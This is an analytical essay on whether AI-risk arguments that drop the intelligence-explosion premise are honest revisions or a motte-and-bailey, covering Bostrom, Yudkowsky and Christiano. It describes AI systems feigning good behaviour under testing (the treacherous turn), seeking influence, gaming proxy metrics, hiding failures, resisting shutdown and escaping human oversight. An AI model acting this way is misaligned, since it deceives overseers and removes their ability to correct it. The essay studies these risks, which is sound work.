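# Dropping the intelligence explosion from AI risk arguments: honest revision or motte-and-bailey

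## The two arguments and the charge against the change

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently strip humanity of control over its future. The best-known argument for taking it seriously took shape between about 2008 and 2014. It depends on a single event, in which a machine improves its own design, becomes better at improving itself as a result, and soon far surpasses its makers. Many later arguments leave that event out. They start from the fact that AI systems have grown steadily more capable as developers used more computing power, data and research to build them, and reach a similarly grave conclusion. Tom Adamczewski described the change in a 2019 essay, *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk*. People still disagree about what it means.

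### The argument from an intelligence explosion

The central idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass any human at every intellectual task would also surpass humans at designing machines, so that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Two writers built a case for catastrophe on it: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, supplied two theses about the goals of intelligent machines. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, joined them to a thesis about the speed of self-improvement, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the whole its fullest statement. In premises, the argument is this:

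1. *Singularity hypothesis.* AI systems that can improve their own intelligence will do so at an accelerating rate, for long enough to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.
2. *First-mover thesis.* The first system to get there will be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one actor achieve complete world domination.
3. *Orthogonality thesis.* More or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, so great intelligence is no guarantee of concern for people.
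4. *Instrumental convergence thesis.* Agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources.
5. *Resources.* People consist of usable matter, and they depend on many other resources to survive.
6. *Conclusion.* Unless its makers have given it the right goals, the first superintelligence could have both the power and the reason to do things that end in human extinction.

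The opening premise has the name that Thorstad (2024) uses for it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which criticizes the premise's growth assumptions as undersupported. The steps from the first-mover thesis onwards follow the philosopher John Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), which analyzes Bostrom's chapter on doom line by line.

Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom treats intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, with possible minds at points all over it. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a machine could be superb at all of these while valuing only the digits of pi for their own sake. That leaves open how likely anyone is to build such a machine. Yudkowsky addresses that likelihood with a further thesis, that human values contain a great deal of information and do not reduce to any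 short instruction such as making people happy. A designer who leaves out part of them may therefore lose nearly everything of value. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) compares the situation to dialing a phone number: getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect the caller to somebody 90% similar to the right person.

Instrumental convergence explains why a harmless-looking goal could be dangerous. A machine that calculates pi will calculate more digits with more hardware, and none if someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to gather resources and remove threats to itself, even without hostility towards anyone. Bostrom lists five such intermediate goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

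Reconstructions of the argument differ in how strong they make the conclusion. Danaher's conclusion covers only what a superintelligence could do. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a formal map of the book's reasoning, Betz (2017) treats a superintelligence explosion as a serious possibility and existential catastrophe as "a plausible *default* outcome" of it. On Betz's reading, the explosion is part of the conclusion as well as the premises, so anyone who drops it has to restate what the argument proves and also find another way to prove it.

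### What the jump contributed

The sudden rise of one system did three jobs in this argument, and only the first is visible in the list of premises.

The intelligence explosion gave a single AI its decisive strategic advantage. An ordinary commercial lead falls far short of world domination, as readers of Bostrom's book found when they put numbers on it in the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, a researcher who later made the case for a slow takeoff, replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce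 a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another participant thought this requirement too high, since a project might steal wealth faster than the world economy creates it, or overpower a few well-chosen targets. Christiano answered that theft on that scale works only for an actor better at it than everyone else, which brought the discussion back to a rapid and unexpected jump.

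The jump also ruled out trial and error. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. Yudkowsky's explosion thesis is that an AI's capability can grow quickly relative to human experience, and he infers that reacting to misbehaving AIs and restraining them will probably not work in the long run. The preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI would then largely determine what happens afterwards. Together with the phone-number point, this means the designers must get the goals almost exactly right in a single attempt. MIRI adds that the goals must also stay intact through "a billion sequential self-modifications".

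The third contribution concerns testing. Bostrom argues that developers cannot establish that an AI is safe by trying it out in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well, because good behaviour under test is itself a convergent instrumental goal. An AI with unfriendly goals does best by behaving as a friendly one would until human opposition can no longer stop it. Bostrom calls the moment when the pretence ends the *treacherous turn*. Developers would struggle to foresee it because smarter systems behave better while AI is weak, and a long record of this would reasonably lead them to conclude that further progress brings further safety.

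A treacherous turn does not require an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's 2012 paper already describes an agent that cooperates while cooperation serves its goal and stops when circumstances change, and Danaher notes that a patient AI could keep up the act for a very long time. A sudden jump in capability matters because a system that rises slowly passes through a period in which it is capable enough to try something but too weak to succeed, and an attempt then would alert everyone. A system that makes the jump in days has almost no such period. Danaher also points out a problem with the argument. If no amount of good behaviour counts as evidence of good goals, a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding. He suspected that Bostrom, as a Bayesian, would want to discount the danger as benign evidence accumulated, but did not find that qualification in the chapter.

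### The scaling-based argument

No single text has the standing for the newer argument that *Superintelligence* has for the older one, and its versions differ in detail. What they share comes to roughly this:

1. *Scaling.* AI systems will go on improving with more computing power, data and research until they exceed people at most of the work that brings power, such as planning, persuasion, programming and science.
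2. *Deployment.* Companies and governments will hand such systems more and more of that work, much of it to agents that pursue goals over long periods, because it pays to do so.
3. *Misalignment.* Developers shape these systems through training without being able to specify or reliably check the goals that result, and by the orthogonality thesis high capability does not correct a bad goal.
4. *Power-seeking.* By instrumental convergence, systems with bad goals will have reason to gain resources and to avoid correction.
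5. *Failure of correction.* People will not find and fix the problem before such systems together hold more power than humanity can take back.
6. *Conclusion.* Humanity could therefore go extinct or permanently lose control of its future.

The theses about goals carry over almost word for word, since neither mentions speed. But instrumental convergence loses some of its force. Bostrom's most dramatic cases of resource acquisition concern an agent without significant rivals, whereas a gradual transition would probably produce a world where an agent is surrounded by others of similar power. He grants that such an agent may not find expansion worthwhile, and that the strategic considerations in such a world are not well understood.

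Without the jump, the argument depends mostly on the premise about failed correction, and that premise needs a different justification. Proponents must show how AIs that are individually less impressive could end up in charge without one system having an overwhelming lead. The AIs might be so numerous and so deeply embedded in economies and armies that their combined power exceeds that of people, in which case proponents must also explain why they would act together or fail in the same direction. Or a single system might exploit conflicts between people. In a comment later added to the reading group, Daniel Kokotajlo proposes a takeover that resembles a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them. He compares it to the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with local allies. Other participants attributed much of the Spaniards' success to disease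 and hostage-taking, so the precedent supports his proposal less clearly than it first appears to. Joe Carlsmith's version, discussed in a later section, relies on abilities such as hacking, moneymaking and social influence. Thorstad replies that the route from these abilities to an existential catastrophe needs a far more detailed argument.

Trial and error is harder to rule out as a safeguard when progress takes years, because developers see many systems fail along the way. Arguments that drop the intelligence explosion can give two other reasons why it might not be enough. The first is that, however slowly capability rises, there is a threshold at which AI systems could first take over if they tried, and methods that worked on weaker systems have to work there without a rehearsal. This version of the one-shot claim doesn't depend on speed, but it does depend on how much developers can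 learn about strong systems from the failures of weak ones. The second reason is that developers under competitive pressure may patch the faults they can see and press on, while everyone else comes to depend on the systems too heavily to switch them off. Nobody would then correct the systems, even though it would still be technically possible.

In the newer argument, a treacherous turn requires deception to go undetected through many tests on many successive systems, including some that would deceive clumsily. Defenders can say that training rewards the appearance of good behaviour and so may teach concealment directly, or that warnings will come and people will ignore them. Experiments and events can support or undermine both claims, so the newer argument partly avoids the problem Danaher identified, but failed predictions also count against it.

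### Four claims about speed

Discussions of the change often run together four ideas that can be true or false separately.

*Foom* is a very fast rise of one AI from about human level to far beyond it, driven by the AI improving itself. The word became associated with a 2008 online debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who argued the sceptical side.

An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so progress accelerates. Foom is one form, but the loop may also run through many systems and laboratories over years. The term is increasingly used in this broader sense. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, is about AI that could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

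A *discontinuity* is a jump in capability well above the previous trend. It doesn't require a feedback loop, since a single insight by human programmers could cause the jump.

*Short timelines* are forecasts that very powerful AI will arrive soon. They don't specify what its arrival will look like, and someone can believe in foom without accepting them. Yudkowsky himself gave the date of an intelligence explosion as an example of something people probably cannot know.

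Progress can be continuous and still very fast, as it is in Bostrom's own model of the explosion. In his model, the rate at which intelligence changes equals the design effort applied to the system (optimization power) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance). If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence *I* while difficulty falls as 1/*I*, the rate of improvement grows as *I*². By the figures that Thorstad reports for Bostrom's version, the first doubling takes 7.5 months. After 17.9 months the system is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, and its intelligence approaches infinity at 18 months. The nine or so doublings after the first together take little more than ten months. The curve has no breaks, but nobody who extrapolated from the first doubling would predict this acceleration.

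Yudkowsky makes a related point with the first human-made critical fission reaction, in Chicago in 1942, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 further neutrons, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi's team to watch it and shut it down. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons were released with a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same multiplication factor, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would have been smooth in either case, but the faster reaction would have left no time to respond. The older argument therefore depended on speed relative to human response, which could come from a discontinuity or from a steep enough curve. Bostrom thought the transition would most likely take somewhere between minutes and years, so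 a person can reject the "minutes" end of that range and still expect an explosion.

### Motte-and-bailey

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced the term "motte-and-bailey" in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), a critique of how some postmodernist writers argue. The term comes from a type of medieval castle. People wanted to live in the bailey, which was pleasant, productive land but hard to defend, and under attack they withdrew to the motte, a cramped stone tower on a mound. In an argument, the bailey is an ambitious claim that people want to use, and the motte is a modest one that they can defend. They retreat to the modest claim when critics challenge them and return to the ambitious one after the critics leave.

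Suppose a health shop puts posters in its window saying that its vitamin pills prevent colds. When a doctor objects, the owner replies that he only meant that vitamins are part of a healthy diet, which is true, but he leaves the posters up.

Many people have since used the term for a fallacy. Shackel clarified in 2014 that this was not strictly correct. The term describes a doctrine with a desirable part and a defensible part, and the trickery lies in how people use the doctrine. The difference matters when several people are involved. If the owner puts up posters promising fewer colds while a trade association tells newspapers that vitamins are part of a healthy diet, neither has committed a fallacy, but the modest claim still protects the ambitious one from criticism. The public case for AI risk also has many authors, some of whom never believed in foom.

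The charge is that proponents won attention for AI risk with the dramatic story of an intelligence explosion and, when critics attacked it, switched to a claim that is much easier to defend, that AI keeps improving and might go badly wrong. On this account, they still say catastrophe is as likely and as close as before, and demand an equally drastic response, although the weaker claim cannot support these conclusions.

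Defenders of the change say that proponents learned from how AI developed and replaced a doubtful premise with better-founded ones, as honest reasoners should. The intelligence explosion was only one reason for the conclusion, and if other premises support that conclusion independently, the urgency can still be justified.

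## Tests for telling a revision from a retreat

The motte-and-bailey charge is hard to apply to people who drop the intelligence explosion, because they keep their conclusion and change a premise, whereas the owner of the health shop swaps a bold conclusion for a modest one. Changing a premise is often an improvement, since any premise might be false and an argument that needs fewer of them is stronger, as long as its conclusion still follows.

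A case that does fit the motte-and-bailey pattern appears in Scott Alexander's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), a blog post that helped popularize Shackel's term. Alexander describes "singularitarians" who are certain that a singularity is coming because they define it as a time when technology is too different to imagine. Few people would deny that technology will probably become very strange. But everywhere else they use the word to mean an intelligence explosion, which is far less certain. Because the same word covers both claims, the case for the vague one seems to support the specific one.

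An author who writes that AI will probably cause human extinction, and that the argument no longer depends on foom, has not swapped the ambitious conclusion for a modest one. A motte-and-bailey charge would have to concern urgency, meaning how probable the catastrophe is, how soon it could come and how drastic a response it calls for. If foom was the reason to think catastrophe probable, or to think there would be no time to respond, then an author who drops foom but keeps the same urgency should give readers another reason for it.

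### Whose argument changed

A motte-and-bailey charge also requires that the same person made both claims, because two people who disagree with each other are not equivocating. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate about AI risk, separates three groups. Group A always defends a sensible claim, group B always makes an extreme one, and group C makes the extreme claim but retreats to the sensible one when challenged. If all three share a label, a critic can find real examples of retreat in group C and use them to dismiss group A. Even if members of group A show that they have been consistent for years, the critic will treat their statements as more of the motte, so no evidence they produce could disprove the accusation.

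Real disputes are usually messier. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* describes a debate in which several people defend the strong claim, others defend the weak one, and others defend slightly different versions of each. They formed their opinions at least partly independently, so the constant shifting an opponent faces need not be anyone's strategy. In *Mob and Bailey* (2023), the pseudonymous writer Screwtape recommends choosing one person, asking what they believe, and finishing that conversation before starting another.

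This doesn't clear groups altogether, since Shackel's term applies to a shared doctrine as well as to a single speaker. Readers who commented on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* suggested that someone who will say in public that the extreme claim is wrong is probably just a moderate, while someone who rejects it only in private, and benefits when others repeat it, looks more like the good cop in a good-cop-bad-cop routine. Outsiders often can't tell which is which. The essay's example is the youth organisations of Finnish political parties, which often make more radical claims than the parent parties, probably partly on purpose and partly because young people are more radical.

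For AI risk, it is fairest to examine what one author, or one organisation with an official position, has said over time. The average view of a whole field is a poor guide because it can shift a long way when people with different arguments join, even if nobody changes their mind.

### The six tests

A reader can put six questions to any author or organisation whose argument has lost the intelligence explosion:

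1. *Disclosure.* Did they say that they had dropped the premise?
2. *Derivation.* Does the conclusion follow without it?
3. *Confidence.* Did their stated probabilities move as the change implies?
4. *Precedence.* Was the weaker argument on record before critics objected to the stronger one?
5. *Prediction.* Did they use the new version to forecast something in advance?
6. *Return.* Does the strong claim reappear later without new evidence?

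The most important test is whether the remaining premises support the conclusion, because even an honest author can be wrong about that. To apply it, a reader writes out the new argument and checks whether any step still assumes the old premise. The steps most likely to do so are those the sudden jump used to support, such as ruling out trial and error. Adamczewski considered the jump crucial to the argument of *Superintelligence*. If he was right, removing it substantially lowers the support for the conclusion unless something replaces it.

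An author passes the disclosure test by naming the premise, explaining why they gave it up and admitting what it used to support. Silence is weaker evidence of a retreat than it may seem, because writers for a general audience leave a lot out, and someone who never believed in an intelligence explosion has nothing to disclose.

Another test is how precisely the author stated the original claim. A LessWrong thread called *the fast takeoff motte bailey* began with a meme making that accusation. When a reader asked for an example, another pointed to conversations that MIRI researchers held in 2021. According to a colleague's paraphrase, Yudkowsky seemed confident that humanity would not pass slowly through a period of half-capable AI. Yudkowsky also wrote that his models "at least permit" such systems to affect the world for an extended period. These statements are compatible, since a person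 can expect one outcome and allow for another, but a critic who heard them on different days might reasonably suspect a retreat. The reader proposed separating two claims. The first was that takeoff and takeover would be very fast. The second was that, if the first turned out to be wrong, regulation would still keep AI from transforming the economy before it took over. Anyone who commits to both in advance can later fall back on the second without changing position.

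The precedence test works because an argument made before an objection existed can't have been invented to escape it. But the earlier text has to contain the argument itself. It must include a case that a transition lasting years would be fatal, not just grant that the transition might take years. An author who fails this test may have done nothing wrong, because people often find good arguments only after a critic forces them to look.

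The prediction test comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos thought that scientists are often right to keep a theory after a prediction fails, so he judged whole research programmes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a research programme is a sequence of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. When something goes wrong, supporters keep the core and adjust the "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses around it. For example, if a planet strays from its calculated orbit, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and looks for another body pulling on the planet.

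A programme is *progressive* if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of those predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if new versions predict nothing new or their predictions keep failing. Edmond Halley used Newtonian mechanics to calculate the return of a comet, which came back where and when he had said. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism. Marxists predicted that the working class would become absolutely poor and that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrially developed society. When neither happened, they devised explanations.

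By Lakatos's standard, there is nothing wrong with changing a hypothesis about how fast AI will improve, as long as the revised theory makes predictions that rival theories and conventional wisdom don't already imply. A forecast that AI systems will keep improving earns little credit because nearly everyone expects it. A forecast that AI systems will learn to recognise tests and behave better during them would earn more, if somebody published it before anyone had observed this behaviour. Proponents of AI risk arguments particularly need intermediate forecasts like this, because nobody would be left to learn from a confirmed prediction of human extinction.

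In Lakatos's scheme, foom was part of the protective belt if an author treated it as one of several ways for AI to become dangerous. But if it was the main reason for expecting a catastrophe at all, an author who gives it up has come close to starting a different programme, which needs support of its own.

Lakatos thought degenerating programmes could recover, so the return test has an exception for new evidence. Someone who abandoned the intelligence explosion as speculative could reasonably take it up again after seeing AI systems do much of the work of AI research. But if the same person told critics that the case for AI risk didn't depend on an intelligence explosion, while still presenting it to sympathetic audiences as the reason to act, that would be a motte-and-bailey in the original sense.

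### A worked example

The confidence test is easiest to explain with numbers, which in this case are invented. Suppose someone thinks that foom has a probability of 0.5, that catastrophe has a probability of 0.6 if foom happens, and that it has a probability of 0.1 if foom doesn't happen. The total risk is:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

Now suppose that critics persuade this person to lower the probability of foom to 0.1. If nothing else changes, the total falls from 35% to 15%:

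0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15

To stay at 35%, the person has to raise the probability of catastrophe without foom from 0.1 to about 0.32. Changing the probability of catastrophe given foom would not be enough, because even if foom meant certain catastrophe, the total would be only 19%. More than tripling the figure for a world without foom needs grounds independent of the old 35% total, such as evidence that training produces deceptive goals or that competition keeps developers from fixing faults they know about.

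Behind this is a rule of probability that Yudkowsky named in 2007, in a post called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Before finding out whether *E* is true, a person's confidence in a hypothesis *H* must equal the average of what it would be after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is:

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*)

An observation and its opposite cannot both raise confidence in the same hypothesis. Yudkowsky illustrated this mistake with the seventeenth-century witch trials described by the priest Friedrich Spee. If an accused woman was afraid in prison, her accusers took her fear as proof of guilt. They also took calm as proof, because they believed witches put on a bold front.

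The person in the example would have put the chance of catastrophe at 60% if they learned that foom was coming and 10% if they learned that it wasn't. If they rule out foom and still say 35%, their estimates are inconsistent. With equal chances of ending at 60% and 35%, they should have started at 47.5%. So either the original estimate was too low or the present one is too high.

The rule has a legitimate exception because it assumes that people have already worked out everything their beliefs imply, when in practice they keep discovering arguments. Someone might find a good new reason to fear gradual progress in the same year that they lose confidence in an intelligence explosion, and the two changes might cancel out.

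That would be a coincidence, and Gregory Lewis, a writer on effective altruism, has argued that such coincidences deserve suspicion. He imagines a man who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend replies that she mainly cares about human welfare, he says that donating to the opera is best for that too. The best option by one standard is rarely also the best by another, so he probably started from the opera and looked for reasons. Lewis calls this pattern *suspicious convergence*. He adds that a biased person may still be right, and that the coincidence is much less surprising if the claim is weaker, such as that the opera does some good for human welfare.

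The arguments with and without an intelligence explosion share their premises about goals, so their conclusions should partly agree. It isn't suspicious for someone to drop the intelligence explosion and still consider AI a serious danger, but it would be if the probability, expected date and recommended policy all stayed the same.

The test is harder to apply if forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive change at the same time. Suppose the totals of 35% and 15% describe the risk once such AI exists, and that any catastrophe would follow soon after. Suppose also that the same person responds to rapid progress by raising the chance that such AI arrives within 20 years from 20% to 70%.

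| | AI arrives within 20 years | Catastrophe if it arrives | Catastrophe within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original view | 0.2 | 0.35 | 7% |
| Earlier arrival, foom retained | 0.7 | 0.35 | 24.5% |
| Earlier arrival, foom mostly dropped | 0.7 | 0.15 | 10.5% |

This person has largely stopped expecting an intelligence explosion and is more worried about the next 20 years than before, without being dishonest. Dropping the premise cut the estimate by more than half from what it would otherwise have been, but a critic who saw only the rise from 7% to 10.5% might conclude that it had made no difference. Readers can't check the effect of dropping the premise when authors publish only a single figure for the risk.

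An earlier date gives people less time to prepare, which is a reason to start sooner. But it doesn't show that there will be no warnings, so a proposal that assumes no warnings still needs an argument for that.

### A trial on the orthogonality thesis

A smaller dispute shows how the tests work. Some critics say that proponents of AI risk use the orthogonality thesis as a motte-and-bailey. The motte is that a highly intelligent AI could in principle have almost any goal. The bailey is that we can infer nothing about an AI's goals from its intelligence. If so, a superintelligent AI would almost certainly have bad goals, because only a tiny share of possible goals are compatible with human survival.

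The name contributes to the confusion because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". One critic ran two small, informal polls on what the thesis implies. In the first, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the second, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The stronger reading also appears in print. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill describes the scenario associated with Bostrom's book and writes that the AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's.

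Defenders reply that the thesis is supposed to be obvious. Its purpose is to correct people who assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become wise and kind on its own. Anyone who cites it as proof that misalignment is likely is mistaken, but that doesn't make the thesis false.

The critics are right about anyone who infers from the thesis alone that misalignment is probable. Almost every developer wants an AI that will not wipe out humanity, and the thesis leaves open whether building one will be easy or hard.

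Equivocation is harder to show in the two best-known proponents. Within one paragraph of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom does move from what is possible to the suggestion that the first superintelligence may have a random or very simple goal unless its makers take special care. But he gives a separate reason for that step, that a simple goal such as calculating pi is technically a lot easier to build in. Even some defenders of the thesis reject that reason. If they are right, Bostrom relied on a bad premise rather than equivocating.

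Yudkowsky once listed orthogonality, instrumental convergence and rapid gains in capability, and concluded that unfriendly AI was a critical problem to solve. A critic objected that none of this showed that the problem was hard. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had promised, in the next sentence, further reasons to think it might be hard. The critic replied that he hadn't seen that sentence.

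The order in which the versions appeared also favours the defenders. Bostrom's 2012 paper already stated the thesis in its modest form, so nobody devised that version later to escape criticism. The prediction test hardly applies, because a claim about what is possible is not a forecast. The motte-and-bailey charge is therefore fair against people who draw the stronger conclusion from the thesis but defend only the weaker one when challenged. Critics can still reasonably complain that such a weak thesis has had too much influence on how likely people think misalignment is.

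### Critics who change their objections

The same questions apply to people who reject the argument for AI risk. A critic might dismiss it on the grounds that an intelligence explosion is implausible, but that objection no longer applies once proponents stop relying on one. The critic may then say that progress will soon stall, or that people will notice faults and fix them, and either could be true. But a critic who was sure the risk was negligible, and is now just as sure for a different reason, needs to explain why their confidence hasn't changed, as does a proponent whose estimate of the risk stays at 35%.

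In the worked example, reducing the probability of foom to zero still leaves a risk of 10%. A critic who calls the risk negligible needs separate grounds for thinking that AI without foom is safe, and having published them before proponents changed their argument counts in the critic's favour. A critic who forecasts that progress will stall by a certain date should also lower their confidence if progress continues past it.

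A version of the return test applies to critics too. Some may keep refuting foom when answering authors who don't rely on it, because foom is easier to attack. Alexander calls this *weak-manning*, which means attacking a real but unrepresentative opponent, and describes it as the mirror image of motte-and-bailey. When the subject is as vague as "AI risk", each side's accusation against the other can sound plausible. Alexander recommends that people stop arguing over the label and state the exact claim in dispute. For AI risk, this would mean saying how probable a catastrophe is, by what date and by what route.

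## Christiano's slow-takeoff argument

Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, rejected foom openly and at length, but still thought humans could permanently lose control of the future to AI. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that weaker AI systems will transform the world before very powerful ones exist. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he explains how such a transition could still end in catastrophe.

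### What "slow" means

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling must come before the first two-year doubling. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which would already be an unprecedented economic upheaval.

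Bostrom's "slow takeoff" is much slower than Christiano's. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A transition of several years could therefore be slow for Christiano and moderate for Bostrom. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reasoning, describes his scenario as much faster than any mainstream view and proposes calling both his position and Yudkowsky's "fast takeoff".

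Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would produce economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. The best system will therefore enter a world that its predecessors have already changed, and its owner will face rivals with similar technology. Investment incentives are another reason to expect this. If a developer can raise some sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform it.

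He then answers the usual arguments for a jump:

- *Humans and chimpanzees.* Humans became vastly more capable than chimpanzees after a short period of evolution, which suggests that a small change in a mind can have enormous effects. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could easily miss simple changes that would have helped. AI developers will be aiming at usefulness throughout.
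- *A missing insight.* A single discovery might turn weak AI into powerful AI. Christiano thinks this is rare in the history of technology, and he expects heavy investment to find the valuable ideas early.
- *A threshold of generality.* An AI might suddenly become able to learn anything. If that ability is so useful, Christiano answers, designers will accept other costs to get it as soon as they can, and the first systems to have it will be weak.
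- *Self-improvement.* Before an AI is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it.

The reply about chimpanzees has received the most detailed criticism. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* assigns only 50% confidence to the claim that simple changes would have made animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful improvement to AI. Researchers have overlooked good ideas before, as when they dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early type. Developers also shape modern systems indirectly, through training, and may not know how to train for the abilities they want. If so, aiming for usefulness would protect them from surprises less than Christiano supposes.

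### The exchange with Yudkowsky

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage in an online chat and then debated it with Christiano. Yudkowsky accepted that less capable systems would come first, but he rejected the second step, that a system with most of the technology would have a comparable share of the effect. He pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

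He gave two reasons why the weaker systems might change little. First, laws and bureaucracy could keep AI out of most of the economy, so output would grow at its usual rate until an AI powerful enough to ignore the rules killed everyone. Second, an AI that could hide only 95% of what its actions meant would have reason to do nothing suspicious, but it might attack after a small gain in ability let it hide everything.

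Christiano answered that AI would overtake human researchers when the two were making progress at roughly the same speed, so at that point its output would take something like a year to double, rather than weeks. He asked why anyone should expect it to overtake them only once it was doubling every few seconds. He also said his forecast would fail if human gatekeepers held up AI research indefinitely, and that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for such research and later changed their minds.

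In his reply, Christiano also kept much of the older picture. He said that after AI first doubles the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving forever, which he did not claim, infinitely many doublings would fit into a single year. So he expected an intelligence explosion in the broad sense of a feedback loop, though he rejected foom and expected no discontinuity. His argument counts as singularity-free because its account of catastrophe does not use that loop as a premise.

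Yudkowsky thought the dispute about growth made little difference to the outcome. He wrote that even if AI did double the world economy over four years, everyone would still die afterwards. Christiano agreed that a few years of warning might not be enough, and his 2019 essay gives his reasons.

### Two routes to losing control

Christiano opens *What failure looks like* by describing the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He thinks failure will probably not look like that. He describes two alternatives, one of which involves no sudden event.

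The first begins with the fact that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure soon afterwards. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and count the results. Trial and error is less useful for helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. Machine learning widens the gap between these two kinds of goal because it searches through huge numbers of strategies.

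Institutions will therefore give AI systems proxies for what they care about. A police force might ask for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security, and the systems would at first deliver both by reducing crime. Later it becomes easier to hide failures and suppress complaints. For a while people notice such abuses and fix them by improving the measure or banning the tactic. But as the systems grow more complicated, fixing these problems becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people give that job to AI too, with another measurable goal. In the end, any attempt at reform has to overcome millions of systems optimizing for something else.

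There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for some time, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the new arrangements were worse than existing lobbying and corporate self-interest. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and writers in 2025 developed a similar idea called gradual disempowerment.

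His second story, "going out with a bang", concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training tests many behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well once it understands its situation, because it must perform well to be deployed. If developers then favour systems that seem honest, the best strategy for such a system is to seem honest, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

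Such systems would be useful for years. They would run businesses, advise governments and take over parts of law enforcement and the military, and people would lose the ability to manage without them. Eventually society would be unable to recover if many automated systems failed together, and from then on an influence-seeking system would have less to gain from cooperation. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack would set off the first failures, which would spread by pushing other systems into unfamiliar conditions. Afterwards people would face capable systems that they could not get rid of.

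Christiano's argument replaces the sudden jump in AI capability with a point of no recovery. Dependence on AI grows smoothly, but the best strategy for the systems already in place changes abruptly. One event can change the incentives of many AIs at once, which explains why they might turn on people at the same time without a secret agreement.

The argument does require influence-seeking to be common, and Christiano writes that he does not know how often training would produce it. A wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. But training modifies systems gradually, so it might instil roughly the right goals before a system is sophisticated enough to benefit from influence-seeking. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time despite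 a serious effort to prevent it.

### Whether people would repair the early failures

Christiano expects visible failures along the way, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears, or a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources to avoid being shut down. He also expects people to understand the general danger, so he has to explain why they would not find and remove the cause.

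He has three answers. First, repairs may be expensive, and people may put them off until there is a clear warning. Second, handling small failures well could also prevent medium-sized ones, so nothing would shock governments into acting before the disaster. Third, detection works only while the overseers understand more than the systems they watch. When AI exceeds human understanding, AI has to do the watching, and the same training pressures apply to it.

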